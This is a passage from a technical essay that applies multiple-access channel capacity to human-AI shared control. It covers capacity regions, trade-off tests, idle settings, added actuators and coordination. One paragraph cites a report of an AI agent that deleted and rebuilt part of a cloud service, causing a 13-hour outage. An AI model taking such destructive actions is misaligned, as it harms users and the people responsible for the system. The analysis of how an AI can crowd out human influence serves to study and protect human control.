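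An analyst can instead bound the total capacity from below and above. Any arrangement the search finds gives a lower bound. The upper bound usually comes from dropping the requirement that the senders act independently, which makes the problem convex again and turns the total capacity into the joint capacity. The bounds are close on the agreement channel with two options, at 1.5 and 1.58 bits, but far apart on the lever, at 0.5 and 1 bit.

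*On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) shows that the upper limit can be arbitrarily loose. Its channels work like a quiz for two players who may not talk. Each player's action is a question and an answer. If the two answers fit the two questions, the outcome shows both questions perfectly, and otherwise it is random. Players who could confer would always find fitting answers, so the joint capacity is as high as the number of questions allows, but players who act independently may almost never find them.

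Seshadri and colleagues also developed an algorithm that finds the total capacity of any two-sender channel to a fixed precision in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any power of the table's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm is efficient for a large family of channels in which one sender has only two actions. This is encouraging for human–AI systems because a person supervising a machine often has just two actions, such as approve and reject.

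Override buttons also make the computation easier. Bühler and Wunder study channels with two actions and two outcomes in which one of the first sender's actions makes the second sender's action irrelevant. If the human is the first sender, that action is an override. They prove that, as long as the AI's rate has at least as much weight as the human's, there is at most one candidate for the maximum in which both agents vary their actions. The analyst can find it with a one-dimensional search and compare it with the arrangements in which one agent always takes the same action.

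### A test for forced trade-offs

A forced trade-off is a part of the boundary on which one agent's rate can rise only if the other's falls. For given independent frequencies, the test is to compare the human's unknown-action and known-action influence. If

I(A;R) = I(A;R|B)

the two corners of the pentagon coincide and the figure is a rectangle. Each agent can then send at its highest rate while the other does the same. If I(A;R) is smaller, there is a sloping edge, along which the agents trade one bit for one bit. The amount they can trade is the difference between the two figures, which is the synergy.

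Like the synergy, the answer holds only for those frequencies. When the AI is idle, the test shows no trade-off on the switch, because the "rectangle" is just a line along the bottom of the graph. The test can mislead even at frequencies that achieve the total capacity, since with the AI idle, the human already sends the whole bit the switch can carry.

A test of the entire region avoids this problem. The test adds each agent's best rate when the other holds still in the position most favorable to that rate, then compares the sum with the total capacity. The total capacity can never exceed this sum. If the two are equal, both agents can have their best rates at once and the region is a rectangle. If the total capacity is smaller, there is a trade-off along part of the boundary.

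| Channel | Human's best rate | AI's best rate | Sum | Total capacity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Switch | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lever | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Agreement channel, n = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Only the two lamps pass the test. On the switch, the shortfall equals each agent's best rate, so the region is a triangle and the agents can at most divide one bit between them. On the agreement channel, each agent can still send half a bit while the other sends its full bit. On the lever, an agent can send its full 0.322 bits only if the other holds still, but if it sends 0.311, the other can send 0.189. Whether 0.189 bits is enough for a human depends on the task. She has lost about 40 per cent of her best rate, which could be trivial when choosing music but serious when steering a car.

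The test also depends on the outcome the analyst chose. For the two carts, the region is a rectangle if R records their full positions. If R records only whether the carts are side by side, each driver has one action that makes the other's irrelevant. Bühler and Wunder show that channels of this type have a triangular region, so taking turns is as good as any other arrangement.

### Three classes of interference

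Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels differently, by asking what happens if the agents can coordinate. They compare the total capacity with the joint capacity, and they also examine a second region in which both agents receive a common signal before they act. In this region, each agent's rate counts only what that agent adds to the outcome beyond the signal, and neither agent knows the other's action except through the signal.

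| Class | Joint capacity | Does the common signal allow new pairs of rates? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interfering | Equal to the total capacity | No | Two lamps |
| Weakly interfering | Equal to the total capacity | Yes | Switch |
| Strongly interfering | Greater than the total capacity | Yes | Lever |

In a non-interfering channel, each agent's action affects a separate aspect of the outcome. Correlating the actions can only reduce the total information the agents send, because one action then partly repeats the other.

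In the switch example, if the two agents act independently and nobody knows either action, the highest rate they can both have is about 0.21 bits, with each moving its switch only occasionally. A common signal lets them take turns. When it is 0, the human holds still and the AI acts, and when it is 1, they swap roles. Each then gets half a bit on average. The total is 1 bit, which the human could have sent alone while the AI stayed idle, so the signal changes only how they can divide it.

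The agreement channel with two options does not fit the scheme perfectly. Its joint capacity of 1.58 bits exceeds its total capacity of 1.5 bits, so Capdepuy's thesis classifies it as strongly interfering. But in his numerical search, a common signal made no new pairs of individual rates achievable. The extra capacity came from information the agents sent jointly, which can't be attributed to either of them.

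The class names "weak" and "strong" describe how much coordination can add to the total, and they don't reliably indicate how much the human can lose. The switch is weakly interfering, yet the human's rate falls to zero when the AI acts at its full rate. The lever is strongly interfering, yet the human can keep more than half of her best rate while the AI sends nearly all of its own. A reader can use the shortfall to tell whether the AI's influence reduces the human's, and the classes to tell whether coordination is worth attempting.

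### A more powerful AI

The examples so far give both agents the same set of actions. To see what happens when the AI becomes much stronger than the human, suppose that the outcome is the sum of two pushes and some noise:

R = A + B + Z

A steering rack that a driver and a motor both push is roughly like this, with Z standing for bumps in the road. Z is Gaussian with variance 1. Each agent's power, meaning the average square of its push, is limited to P_A for the human and P_B for the AI. Together with the noise, these limits keep the rates finite.

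Normally distributed pushes make the best use of a given power, and they do so for all three conditions at once. One pentagon is therefore the whole region:

R_A ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P_A)

R_B ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P_B)

R_A + R_B ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P_A + P_B)

*Cores of Cooperative Games in Information Theory* (2009), which treats the senders as players who divide the capacity among themselves, likewise finds that the additive form of this channel is simpler to describe than the discrete forms.

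Let the human's power be 3. If the AI does nothing, she has ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. If the AI sends at its full rate, she keeps what is left of the total:

½ log₂(1 + 3 / (1 + P_B))

In this formula the AI's power is simply added to the noise.

| AI's power | AI's full rate | Total capacity | Human keeps if the AI sends at its full rate | AI keeps if the human sends at her full rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
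| 3 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 2 | 2.12 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 255 | 4 | 4.01 | 0.008 | 3.01 |

At a power of 255, the AI's typical push is about nine times as strong as the human's. She can still send 0.008 bits per step, so she would need about 120 steps to convey one yes-or-no decision, compared with one step when the AI is idle.

Making the AI stronger enlarges the capacity region. Raising P_B leaves the limit on the human's rate at 1 bit and relaxes the other two conditions. Every pair of rates that was possible with the weaker AI is still possible, because the stronger AI can use less than its full power. The human's rate falls from 0.40 to 0.008 bits because the two operate at the corner of the region that is best for the AI.

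At the opposite corner, the human keeps her full bit whatever the AI's power. An AI with a power of 3 gives up 60 per cent of its full rate there, while one with a power of 255 gives up only 25 per cent, about 1 bit out of 4. So as the AI's power grows, the human loses more if the AI takes its full rate, but the AI gives up a smaller share of its own rate if it leaves hers intact.

The corner that is best for the human can be reached only if the observer decodes the AI's pushes before reading the human's, so the AI has to choose its pushes from a set of sequences that the observer knows. If the pushes are too unpredictable to decode, they act as noise. To leave the human 0.9 bits, the AI would then have to limit its power to about 0.2, and its own rate could be no more than 0.14 bits. With pushes that the observer can decode, the human has 1 bit and the AI has 3. In this example, an AI whose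 actions are easy to read can have far more influence without reducing the human's.

### When both lose

Two agents won't necessarily end up on the boundary. On the agreement channel with two options, if both choose at random and nobody decodes their sequences, each has 0.5 bits of influence, although the region contains the point where each has 0.75. When the agents are inside the region, both can gain or lose influence at the same time. For example, if each agent on the switch plays 1 a tenth of the time, each has about 0.21 bits of influence. If both then start playing at random, neither has any.

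One agent can also lose influence without the other gaining any. If the human sets the switch at random and an idle AI starts to do the same, she loses her whole bit and the AI's influence stays at zero. Neither agent's action alone then gives any information about the light, so an observer who records only her loss would be wrong to conclude that the AI has taken control of it.

Both agents can also lose because the region itself shrinks. In the steering example with a power of 3 for each agent, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 reduces each agent's maximum rate from 1 bit to 0.40 and the total capacity from 1.40 bits to 0.66. No redistribution between the agents can make up for this, whereas agents that have drifted into the interior of an unchanged region can recover by changing how they act.

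In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion without using information theory. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control in this sense is not always zero-sum, because several parties can lose it at the same time, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it. They do not deny that some conflicts are zero-sum. For instance, a government that uses AI to restrict what its citizens can say or do strengthens its own control at their expense.

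One of their examples involves two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until the price of a book passed 23 million dollars. Each seller still controlled its own price, but neither could sell the book. In the terms used here, this counts as the point moving inwards, because the marketplace still worked and either seller could have escaped by pricing differently.

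Other examples are closer to a shrinking region. Chin and colleagues describe an AI agent that deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. While a service is down, every request has the same result, so the channel from users' actions to the outcome carries no information, however the users coordinate. Chin and colleagues also worry about many firms depending on the same few providers. In a 2025 survey they cite, three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' paid access to large language models, so one provider's failure could take control away from many firms at once.

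These cases support the general claim that one party's loss of control need not be another's gain. They do not test the channel model, because nobody measured the influence of the booksellers or the cloud customers in bits. The model lets an analyst distinguish situations that look alike from the human's side. If her rate has fallen, the analyst can check whether the AI's rate has risen, whether the pair of rates has moved inside the region, or whether the region has shrunk. Restraining the AI would help in the first case. In the second, both may gain from changing how they act, and in the third, someone has to repair the environment.

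## Adding actuators

An actuator is any means by which an agent changes the environment, such as a motor, a switch or a software command. Adding one to a system that a human and an AI share may give an agent more ways to affect the same outcome, as when someone fits extra buttons to a staircase light. It may also let an agent affect new outcomes, as when a lane-keeping system is extended to control the headlights. In other cases, the new actuator may be the AI itself, joining a human who used to act alone.

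Giving new actions to agents who already share the channel can't shrink the capacity region as long as the old actions keep their effects, but adding an AI to the channel can shrink it.

### Extra actions on an existing channel

If the human or the AI gets a new action, the new region of achievable rates contains the whole of the old one. The table p(r|a,b) gains some rows, and the old rows stay the same. For any pair of rates in the old region, the two agents can still use the frequencies that made it achievable by giving the new action probability zero. The new rows then contribute nothing to I(A;R|B), I(B;R|A) or I(A,B;R), so all three limits keep their old values and the pair is also in the new region.

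If the AI's policy is fixed, giving the human another action can't reduce her empowerment, because she need not use it. Giving the AI another action can reduce her empowerment, because she doesn't control whether the AI uses it. The region describes what the two could do, so enlarging it doesn't commit the AI to the options that suit her.

The number of outcomes limits the growth:

I(A,B;R) = H(R) − H(R|A,B) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ (number of outcomes)

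A light that is either on or off can carry at most 1 bit, however many switches the two agents have. Each agent's rate also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of its actions. In his thesis, Capdepuy applies both limits to an agent on a ring of six tiles that can step left, step right or stay put. If a motionless second agent occupies one tile, five tiles remain. Three actions allow at most 1.58 bits per step, and five tiles allow at most 2.32 bits over any number of steps. In a single step, the number of actions is the tighter limit, so a new action such as a two-tile jump could help. Over five steps, the agent has 243 possible action sequences but only five tiles to end on, so more actions wouldn't help.

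Watanabe and Kamoi (2007) make the limit more precise in *A Formulation of the Channel Capacity of Multiple-Access Channel*, where they prove that two senders can always reach the total capacity with no more actions each than R has values. While the AI's behaviour stays fixed, each of the human's actions produces a distribution over the values of R. If R has m values, she can reproduce any mixture of more than m such distributions with a mixture of at most m of them. When her behaviour is already optimal, switching to these fewer actions leaves the information unchanged.

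For a yes-or-no outcome, two actions per agent are enough, and a third raises the total only if it works better than one of those two. The driver whose car takes the wrong branch one time in four would go from 0.19 bits to 1 bit with a second set of controls that always worked, but would gain nothing from a second set with the same fault.

The theorem concerns the total, which can stay the same even when a new action matters a great deal to one agent. Suppose the human on the staircase gets two extra buttons that force the light on or off regardless of both switches. The region is still the same triangle, with 1 bit for the two agents to divide. But when the AI flips its switch at random, the buttons raise her unknown-action influence from zero to a full bit. If the AI gets the buttons instead, the triangle is again unchanged, but the AI can now set the light whatever she does. Comparing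 only the regions would not distinguish these three staircases.

### An AI with no idle setting

The proof that regions never shrink requires the old table to survive inside the new one. When an AI joins a human who acted alone, the old table p(r|a) survives only if the AI has some action b₀ that leaves her actions with exactly the effects they had before:

p(r|a,b₀) = p(r|a)

We call this an idle setting. While the AI uses it, the human can still reach her original capacity. Without such a setting, she may lose influence that no AI policy can restore.

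For example, a human who pushes the lever alone can move it either way, which gives her 1 bit. If an AI must also push one way or the other every time, the best it can do for her is to always push the same way. The lever then moves that way when she pushes that way too, and moves at random when she pushes the other way.

| Who acts on the lever | Human's best rate, in bits | Total capacity, in bits |
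|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1 | 1 |
| Human and an AI that always has to push | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Human and an AI that can also let go | 1 | 1 |

When the AI has no idle setting, the human's best rate falls by two thirds. The total rate also halves, so as long as the two choose independently, the AI doesn't gain what the human loses. Letting the AI release the lever removes both losses.

An actuator can still affect the system when it is switched off, so "off" may not be an idle setting. A steering motor may add friction even without power, and a machine takes up space whether or not it moves. Capdepuy studied this effect on the ring of six tiles, using a second agent that never acts and only blocks the way. The first agent, which knows both positions, has 1.58 bits per step when the ring is otherwise empty. If the obstacle covers one tile, this falls to 1.35 bits on average, because the agent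 has only two places to go when it is next to the obstacle. With four tiles covered it has 1 bit, and with five it cannot move and has none.

The result reverses if the agent doesn't know where it starts. On an empty ring, a step to the left from an unknown tile could end anywhere, so the final position carries no information about the step and the agent has zero bits. If the obstacle covers four tiles, a step to the left always ends on the left-hand free tile and a step to the right always ends on the other one. The agent then has one bit, because the obstacle makes the results of its actions predictable. So a passive device can add to a person's influence, depending partly on what she knows.

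Whether doing nothing is harmless can also depend on the state. Capdepuy gives the example of a bathroom with room for one. Suppose the two agents are a person and a cleaning robot. If both are outside and the robot stays put, the person can enter or not, which gives her 1 bit. If the robot is inside and stays put, she remains outside whatever she does and has 0 bits. Staying put is therefore an idle setting for the robot only when it is outside.

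### The corridor with a "stay" action

Capdepuy and colleagues used the two carts in the corridor to test how much one extra action can change. They calculated a single step with the carts starting in contact, one empty tile apart or two empty tiles apart. Each cart can only go left or right in one version and can also stay in the other, where a cart that drives at a stationary one doesn't move. For each of the six resulting channels, the 2012 paper reports the total capacity and the joint capacity, which is the most the two carts could convey if they could correlate their actions.

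| Start | Left and right only: total and joint capacity | With "stay": total capacity | With "stay": joint capacity | Class with "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 | Strongly interfering |
| One empty tile apart | 2 | 2.92 | 3 | Strongly interfering |
| Two empty tiles apart | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 | Non-interfering |

Without "stay", all three channels are non-interfering, even where the carts can collide. When the carts start side by side, the four combinations of actions lead to four different outcomes, so neither driver can hide what the other did. When they start with one empty tile between them and both try to enter it, chance decides which cart gets there, but no other pair of actions produces either result, so the positions still reveal both actions.

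A collision can stop the human from reaching the tile she wanted, but the calculation measures how well the outcome distinguishes her actions, regardless of which outcome she prefers.

"Stay" makes different actions lead to the same outcome. When the carts start on tiles 2 and 3, they end on these tiles:

| Touching carts | AI: left | AI: stay | AI: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: left | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 |
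| Human: stay | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Human: right | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |

Nine combinations of actions lead to only six outcomes, because four of them leave both carts where they started. If the drivers could make all six outcomes equally likely, they would convey log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, the joint capacity. If they act independently, each does best to move away from the other half the time and use each of the other two actions a quarter of the time. Both carts then stay still in a quarter of the rounds, and together the drivers convey 2.5 bits.

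With one empty tile between the carts, there are eight possible outcomes, and information is lost only when both carts drive for the middle tile. Coordinated drivers can avoid this entirely, make all eight outcomes equally likely and convey 3 bits. Independent drivers can only make it rare, and they reach 2.92 bits if each heads for the middle about a quarter of the time. With two empty tiles, the carts can't reach the same tile in one step, so all nine combinations of moves lead to different outcomes. This gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with or without coordination.

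The extra action therefore enlarges the region at every distance and turns two non-interfering channels into strongly interfering ones. Capdepuy and colleagues stress how large an effect such a small change has. Despite the strong interference, the drivers can both gain. When the carts touch and the drivers use the frequencies just described, each has 1.25 bits at the same time as the other, compared with 1 bit before. The AI also cannot push the human below the 1 bit she had before, since she can always choose between "left" and "stay", and the position of her own cart shows which she did.

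The interference limits how much more each can gain. The outcome shows whether the human stayed or drove right only if the AI moved out of the way. She could send 1.58 bits if the AI always moved out of the way, but an AI that always makes the same move sends nothing. The human's and the AI's best individual rates add up to 3.17 bits, but the total capacity is 2.5 bits. This leaves a shortfall of 0.67 bits, whereas there was none before the actuators were added.

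The effect also depends on which sender gets the new action. If only the AI can stay put, its rate can rise from 1 bit to 1.27 bits while the human's stays at 1 bit.

Zero synergy at the total capacity isn't enough to show that two agents don't interfere, a question Capdepuy left open in his thesis. The touching carts are a counterexample. Their channel is strongly interfering, but its synergy is zero whenever the two agents choose their actions independently, at any frequencies. If both carts are still on their starting tiles, learning that the human stayed doesn't help in guessing whether the AI stayed or drove left, and every other outcome already reveals both actions.

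### Pushing in different directions

In the corridor, two empty tiles are enough to separate the agents' effects completely, but the effects of continuous actuators can overlap to any degree. For example, a floating platform might have two thrusters, one for the human and one for the AI, that each push back and forth along a fixed line. R is the platform's displacement across the water, and waves add some noise in every direction. The agents compete as they would on a steering rack if the two lines coincide, but each has its own coordinate to control if the lines cross at right angles.

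Let h_A and h_B be arrows of length 1 along the two lines, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Then

R = h_A·A + h_B·B + Z

where the noise Z has variance 1 in each direction, and P_A and P_B again limit the power of the pushes. This is a small case of the vector Gaussian channel that Yu, Rhee and colleagues, in *Iterative Water-filling for Gaussian Vector Multiple Access Channels*, analysed in 2004. Their limit on the sum of the rates compares how widely the outcomes spread with how widely the noise alone would spread them. Here it becomes

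R_A + R_B ≤ ½ log₂ det(I + P_A h_A h_Aᵀ + P_B h_B h_Bᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. To work out the determinant, let the first axis run along the human's line, so that h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (ρ, √(1 − ρ²)). The matrix then has 1 + P_A + P_B ρ² and 1 + P_B(1 − ρ²) on its diagonal and P_B ρ√(1 − ρ²) in the other two places. Multiplying out and cancelling gives

R_A + R_B ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P_A + P_B + P_A·P_B(1 − ρ²))

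The limits on the individual rates, ½ log₂(1 + P_A) and ½ log₂(1 + P_B), don't depend on the angle, because each applies when the other agent's pushes are already known. When the lines coincide, ρ is 1, the last term disappears, and the formula reduces to the scalar one, which *Sparse Regression Codes* (2019) also states. When the lines are perpendicular, ρ is 0, the bracketed expression factors into (1 + P_A)(1 + P_B), and the region is a rectangle.

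With a power of 3 for the human and 15 for the AI, their best rates are 1 bit and 2 bits.

| Angle between the lines | ρ | Total capacity, in bits | Human keeps if the AI sends at its full rate, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| 26° | 0.9 | 2.39 | 0.39 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2.86 | 0.86 |
| 90° | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Turning the AI's thruster by 26 degrees triples the number of bits the human keeps. The angle also protects her against a much stronger AI. The AI pushes along only one line, so an observer can exclude its pushes by measuring only movement perpendicular to that line, where her own pushes still have power P_A(1 − ρ²). At 26 degrees, she keeps 0.33 bits against an AI with a power of 255, compared with 0.008 when the two thrusters' lines coincide, and she keeps at least 0.32 however powerful the AI becomes.

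She has this protection only if the whole displacement matters to her. If she cares only about movement along her own line, R is a single number, and the AI's push adds P_B·ρ² to its noise power. At 60 degrees she then keeps 0.35 bits instead of 0.86. The two cases give the same figure only when the lines coincide or cross at right angles.

Radio engineers faced the same problem in mobile networks where many phones transmit at once on the same frequencies. Each phone gets a characteristic waveform, and the overlap between two waveforms corresponds to ρ. In *Information Theory*, Verdú credits his 1986 and 1989 papers with the formula for the capacity region in terms of these waveforms, and notes that various authors have used it to choose better waveforms. A designer who can decide where to mount a thruster, or which settings a software agent may change, has a similar freedom.

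An agent with several thrusters must also decide how to divide its power among them. Yu and colleagues find the best division for the total capacity by letting the agents take turns. Each treats the other's pushes as additional noise and puts its power into the quietest directions first, filling them to a common level like water in an uneven basin. Because the problem is convex, the method reaches the total capacity from any starting point, without the local maxima that can trap a search on discrete tables. After one round, the sum is within half a nat (0.72 bits) per agent and per dimension of the outcome of the total capacity. *The Gaussian Multiuser Channel Capacity Region* (2026) still relies on this method and reports that a few rounds are typically enough.

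Giving the AI a second thruster can enlarge the region while lowering the human's rate. When the two push along lines at right angles, she has 1 bit, the AI has 2 and neither disturbs the other. The AI then gets another thruster along her line, but its total power stays at 15. Noise and the human's pushes add up to a power of 4 on her line and 1 on the other, so the AI puts 6 into her line and 9 into its own, bringing both to 10. The total capacity rises from 3 bits to 3.32. But if the AI sends at the full rate that this division allows, the human keeps only 0.26 bits. If the observer can decode the AI's pushes first, the human keeps her full bit and the AI still gains 0.32 bits.

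Arrangements that treat the agents quite differently can also have the same total. In an example from Yu and colleagues, both agents can push in both directions and each has a power of 2. The agents reach the total capacity whether each splits its power evenly between the two directions or each pushes only in a different direction from the other.

| Arrangement | An agent's full rate, in bits | What the other then keeps, in bits | Total, in bits |
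|---|---|---|---|
| Both push in both directions | 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| One direction each | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

A designer who looks only at total control has no reason to prefer separate directions to a shared one, but a human who doubts that the AI will hold back has good reason to want a direction of her own. Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that seek as much control as possible to separate their effects in this way or find some means of coordinating.

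### Judging a proposed actuator

Suppose a manufacturer wants to let a lane-keeping system brake as well as steer. An analyst can work through these questions before anyone fits the brakes:

1. Does R cover what the new device changes, and is it the same before and after? If R records only the angle of the wheels, the brakes don't appear in the calculation at all. If the analyst adds speed to R only in the "after" case, the region will seem to grow for no other reason than the longer list of outcomes.

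2. Is there a setting that leaves the driver's own actions exactly as effective as before, and does it work in every state that matters? Brakes that release fully have an idle setting. Brakes that drag slightly don't, nor does a system that refuses to let go above a certain speed.

3. What limits the total now? If it is already close to the logarithm of the number of outcomes, a new actuator can do little except change who has the influence. If the outcomes are plentiful and the actions few or unreliable, there is room for both agents to gain.

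4. Does the device act on something the driver already controls? She sets the speed with her pedals, so automatic brakes push along the same line as she does. Automatic headlights, if she has never used hers, would act on a part of the outcome that she leaves alone.

5. How much influence does the driver have before and after, with the system idle, with the system following its intended policy and with the system sending at its full rate? If the total rises but her figure falls in the last case, her share depends on the system's restraint or on an observer's ability to decode what it does. The manufacturer should then have to show that one of the two will hold on the road.

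## Coordinating the two agents' actions

A human and an AI that each push the lever at random together convey 0.5 bits, because half the time they push in opposite directions and chance decides where the lever goes. If they always push the same way, and use each direction equally often, the lever's position shows what both of them did. I(A,B;R) then rises to 1 bit, the most that two positions can carry.

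The lever's total capacity is 0.5 bits, for independent actions, and its joint capacity is 1 bit, for correlated ones. The difference matters when two agents have to move the lever through a particular sequence of positions because, as Capdepuy and colleagues point out, they can't be certain of success unless they coordinate. But the joint capacity doesn't show which agent's influence accounts for the extra half bit, or how much the two have to communicate to gain it.

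### What a shared signal adds

Agents who act at the same moment can coordinate only through the common source of information, which Capdepuy and colleagues call C. Suppose a bell rings in half the rounds, at random, and both agents push left when it rings and right when it doesn't. The lever now carries a full bit, but it shows only whether the bell rang, so someone who heard the bell learns nothing from the lever.

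Since C affects the outcome only through the two actions, the information in the outcome splits into two parts:

I(A,B;R) = I(C;R) + I(A,B;R|C)

I(C;R) is how much the outcome reveals about the signal, and I(A,B;R|C) is how much it reveals about the agents' actions to someone who already knows the signal. The 2012 paper proves that a signal can't raise I(A,B;R|C) above the total capacity. This is because I(A,B;R|C) is an average over the values of the signal. For each value, the agents choose independently, so each term in the average is at most the total capacity, and so is the average.

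On the lever, the agents exchange one part for the other as they listen to the bell more closely:

| How often each agent goes against the bell | Bits about the bell | Bits beyond the bell | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 11 times in 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Never | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A common signal also allows new pairs of individual influences, I(A;R|C) and I(B;R|C), on the switch and the lever. On the switch, for example, the agents can get half a bit each by taking turns. All of this gain comes from time sharing, because for each value of the signal the agents have a pair of influences that independent agents could also have, and averaging over the signal mixes these pairs. On the lever, the signal adds pairs between 0.32 bits for one agent alone and 0.19 bits for each. The capacity region for decoded rates already includes time sharing, so the signal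 does not enlarge it.

Taking turns also produces a correlation that looks like imitation. In Capdepuy's thesis, the actions of agents who take turns on the switch have about 0.12 bits of mutual information because the agents never both play 1, although neither copies the other.

### Who receives the gain

If both agents push the lever in the direction signaled by a bell, neither gains any influence. If the human chooses the direction and the AI copies her, their pushes match just as before, but her influence rises from 0.32 bits with an idle AI to the full 1 bit. The AI adds no influence of its own because her action determines the AI's, which makes I(B;R|A) zero.

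| Channel | Human's influence with an idle AI, in bits | With a following AI, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | 0.32 | 1 |
| Agreement channel, n = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement channel, n = 100 | 1 | 6.64 |
| Two lamps | 1 | 1 |
| Switch | 1 | 0 |

The agreement channel shows the largest gain. If an idle AI always picks supplier 1, the human can only order from supplier 1 or order nothing, however many suppliers there are. If the AI copies her, she can order from any of the n suppliers, which gives her log₂ n bits. With two suppliers, she has one bit either way, but copying replaces the option of ordering nothing with the option of ordering from supplier 2. A copying AI never disagrees with her, so she would need a separate way to cancel.

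In the switch example, the user has no influence over the light if the AI always copies her action, because the light then stays off whatever she does. She has none if the AI always does the opposite either, because the light then stays on. The AI helps her most here by keeping its own action fixed. Whether imitation helps therefore depends on the table p(r|a,b), and an assistant trained to mirror its user in one setting could remove the user's influence in another.

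The AI can help her without copying her perfectly. If it pushes the wrong way on the lever with probability ε, the lever ends up where she wants it with probability 1 − ε/2, and she has 1 − h(ε/2) bits. An AI that copies her correctly nine times in ten gives her 0.71 bits. One that copies her correctly more than about 64 per cent of the time is better for her than an idle AI that always pushes the same way.

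The record of matched pushes would look the same if the human copied the AI. A tired operator who approves whatever the AI recommends produces a log with I(A,B;R) = 1 bit, and so does an operator whose decisions the AI carries out faithfully. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to change one agent's action and see whether the other's changes too. To follow the human, the AI must know her push before it acts, and an opposing AI could use the same knowledge against her.

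When a single agent owns both actuators, any gain from coordinating them goes to that agent. Capdepuy notes that a robot with two arms gets the full benefit, including the part that two separate agents would have to attribute to their common signal.

### How much coordination can add

On the lever, coordination doubles the capacity. Capdepuy and colleagues searched for channels on which coordination more than doubles it. They considered channels with two actions per agent, four outcomes, and probabilities that are multiples of one quarter. Each of the four combinations of actions then has 35 possible outcome distributions, which gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, possible channels. For each channel they sampled, they computed the total capacity, the joint capacity and the correlation I(A;B) at the joint capacity.

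The joint capacity was never more than twice the total capacity, and the same limit held in other searches with different numbers of actions and outcomes. Capdepuy conjectures in his thesis that it holds for all channels of the size searched, but he could not prove it. Bühler and Wunder's example suggests that the algorithm used to compute the total capacity can stop too early and give too low a figure. That error would make the gain from coordination look too large, so it can't explain the absence of gains above a factor of two.

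Thomas proved in 1987 that two senders can at most double their total capacity by watching past outcomes. But coordination through past outcomes alone is more limited than the joint capacity allows, so the theorem doesn't settle the question.

The pattern does not hold for channels in general. On the agreement channel, coordinated agents can make all n + 1 outcomes equally likely by matching on each option with probability 1/(n + 1) and deliberately disagreeing with the same probability. The joint capacity is therefore log₂(n + 1), which grows without limit, while the total capacity stays below 1.6 bits for every n. The following proof of this bound is an original, unpublished derivation.

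Let pᵢ be the probability that the human picks option i and qᵢ the probability that the AI does. Outcome i has probability pᵢqᵢ, and "nothing happens" has the remaining probability, r₀. The actions determine the outcome, so I(A,B;R) equals H(R). Let xᵢ be the square root of pᵢqᵢ.

1. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so xᵢ ≤ (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. Summing over all options gives Σxᵢ ≤ 1.

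2. The entropy of the outcome is

   H(R) = r₀ log₂(1/r₀) + Σ xᵢ² log₂(1/xᵢ²)

   = r₀ log₂(1/r₀) + 2 Σ xᵢ · xᵢ log₂(1/xᵢ)

3. For any t between 0 and 1, t log₂(1/t) is at most (log₂ e)/e, or about 0.531. It reaches this value at t = 1/e.

4. Applying this limit to r₀ and to each xᵢ gives

   H(R) ≤ 0.531 + 2 × 0.531 × Σxᵢ ≤ 3 × 0.531 < 1.6

Without coordination, the agents can always get 1.5 bits by ignoring all but two of the options. If coordination could at most double their capacity, the joint capacity would have to stay below 3.2 bits, but with nine options it is already log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Subtracting 0.443·Σxᵢ² from the first term of H(R) and adding it to the second, before bounding each, lowers the upper bound on capacity without coordination to 1.52 bits. The joint capacity with eight options is 3.17 bits, more than twice that bound, so the doubling limit fails from eight options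 onward. It still holds with seven, where the joint capacity is exactly 3 bits, twice what the agents can always get without coordination.

| Options, n | Total capacity, in bits | Joint capacity, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 1.5 to 1.52 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.5 to 1.52 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 1.5 to 1.52 | 6.66 |

Independent agents who spread their choices over many options almost never match, and if they concentrate on a few options to match more often, they leave the rest unused. A search over channels with two actions per agent couldn't have revealed this, because the smallest agreement channel that breaks the pattern has eight actions per agent. Capdepuy's conjecture for the smaller channels remains open.

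Seshadri and colleagues had already constructed quiz-like channels that made it unlikely that any fixed factor would hold in general. The agreement channel supports the same conclusion with an ordinary rule for joint decisions, that two parties must approve the same thing.

### The price in correlation

Capdepuy and colleagues expected coordination to raise capacity by no more than the correlation it required. This held for most of their channels, but not for the agreement channel with two options. To reach that channel's joint capacity, the agents match in two thirds of the rounds instead of half. Their actions then share 0.082 bits of information, while the capacity rises by 0.085 bits. The researchers could not explain the excess, but suggested that the shared information might count twice.

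If each agent uses both actions equally often and their actions match in a share m of the rounds, the correlation between their actions is I(A;B) = 1 − h(m). Together they convey m bits on the lever and h(m) + m bits on the agreement channel with two options.

| Rounds in which the actions match | Correlation, in bits | Gain on the lever, in bits | Gain on the agreement channel, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
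| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.043 |
| 67% | 0.082 | 0.167 | 0.085 |
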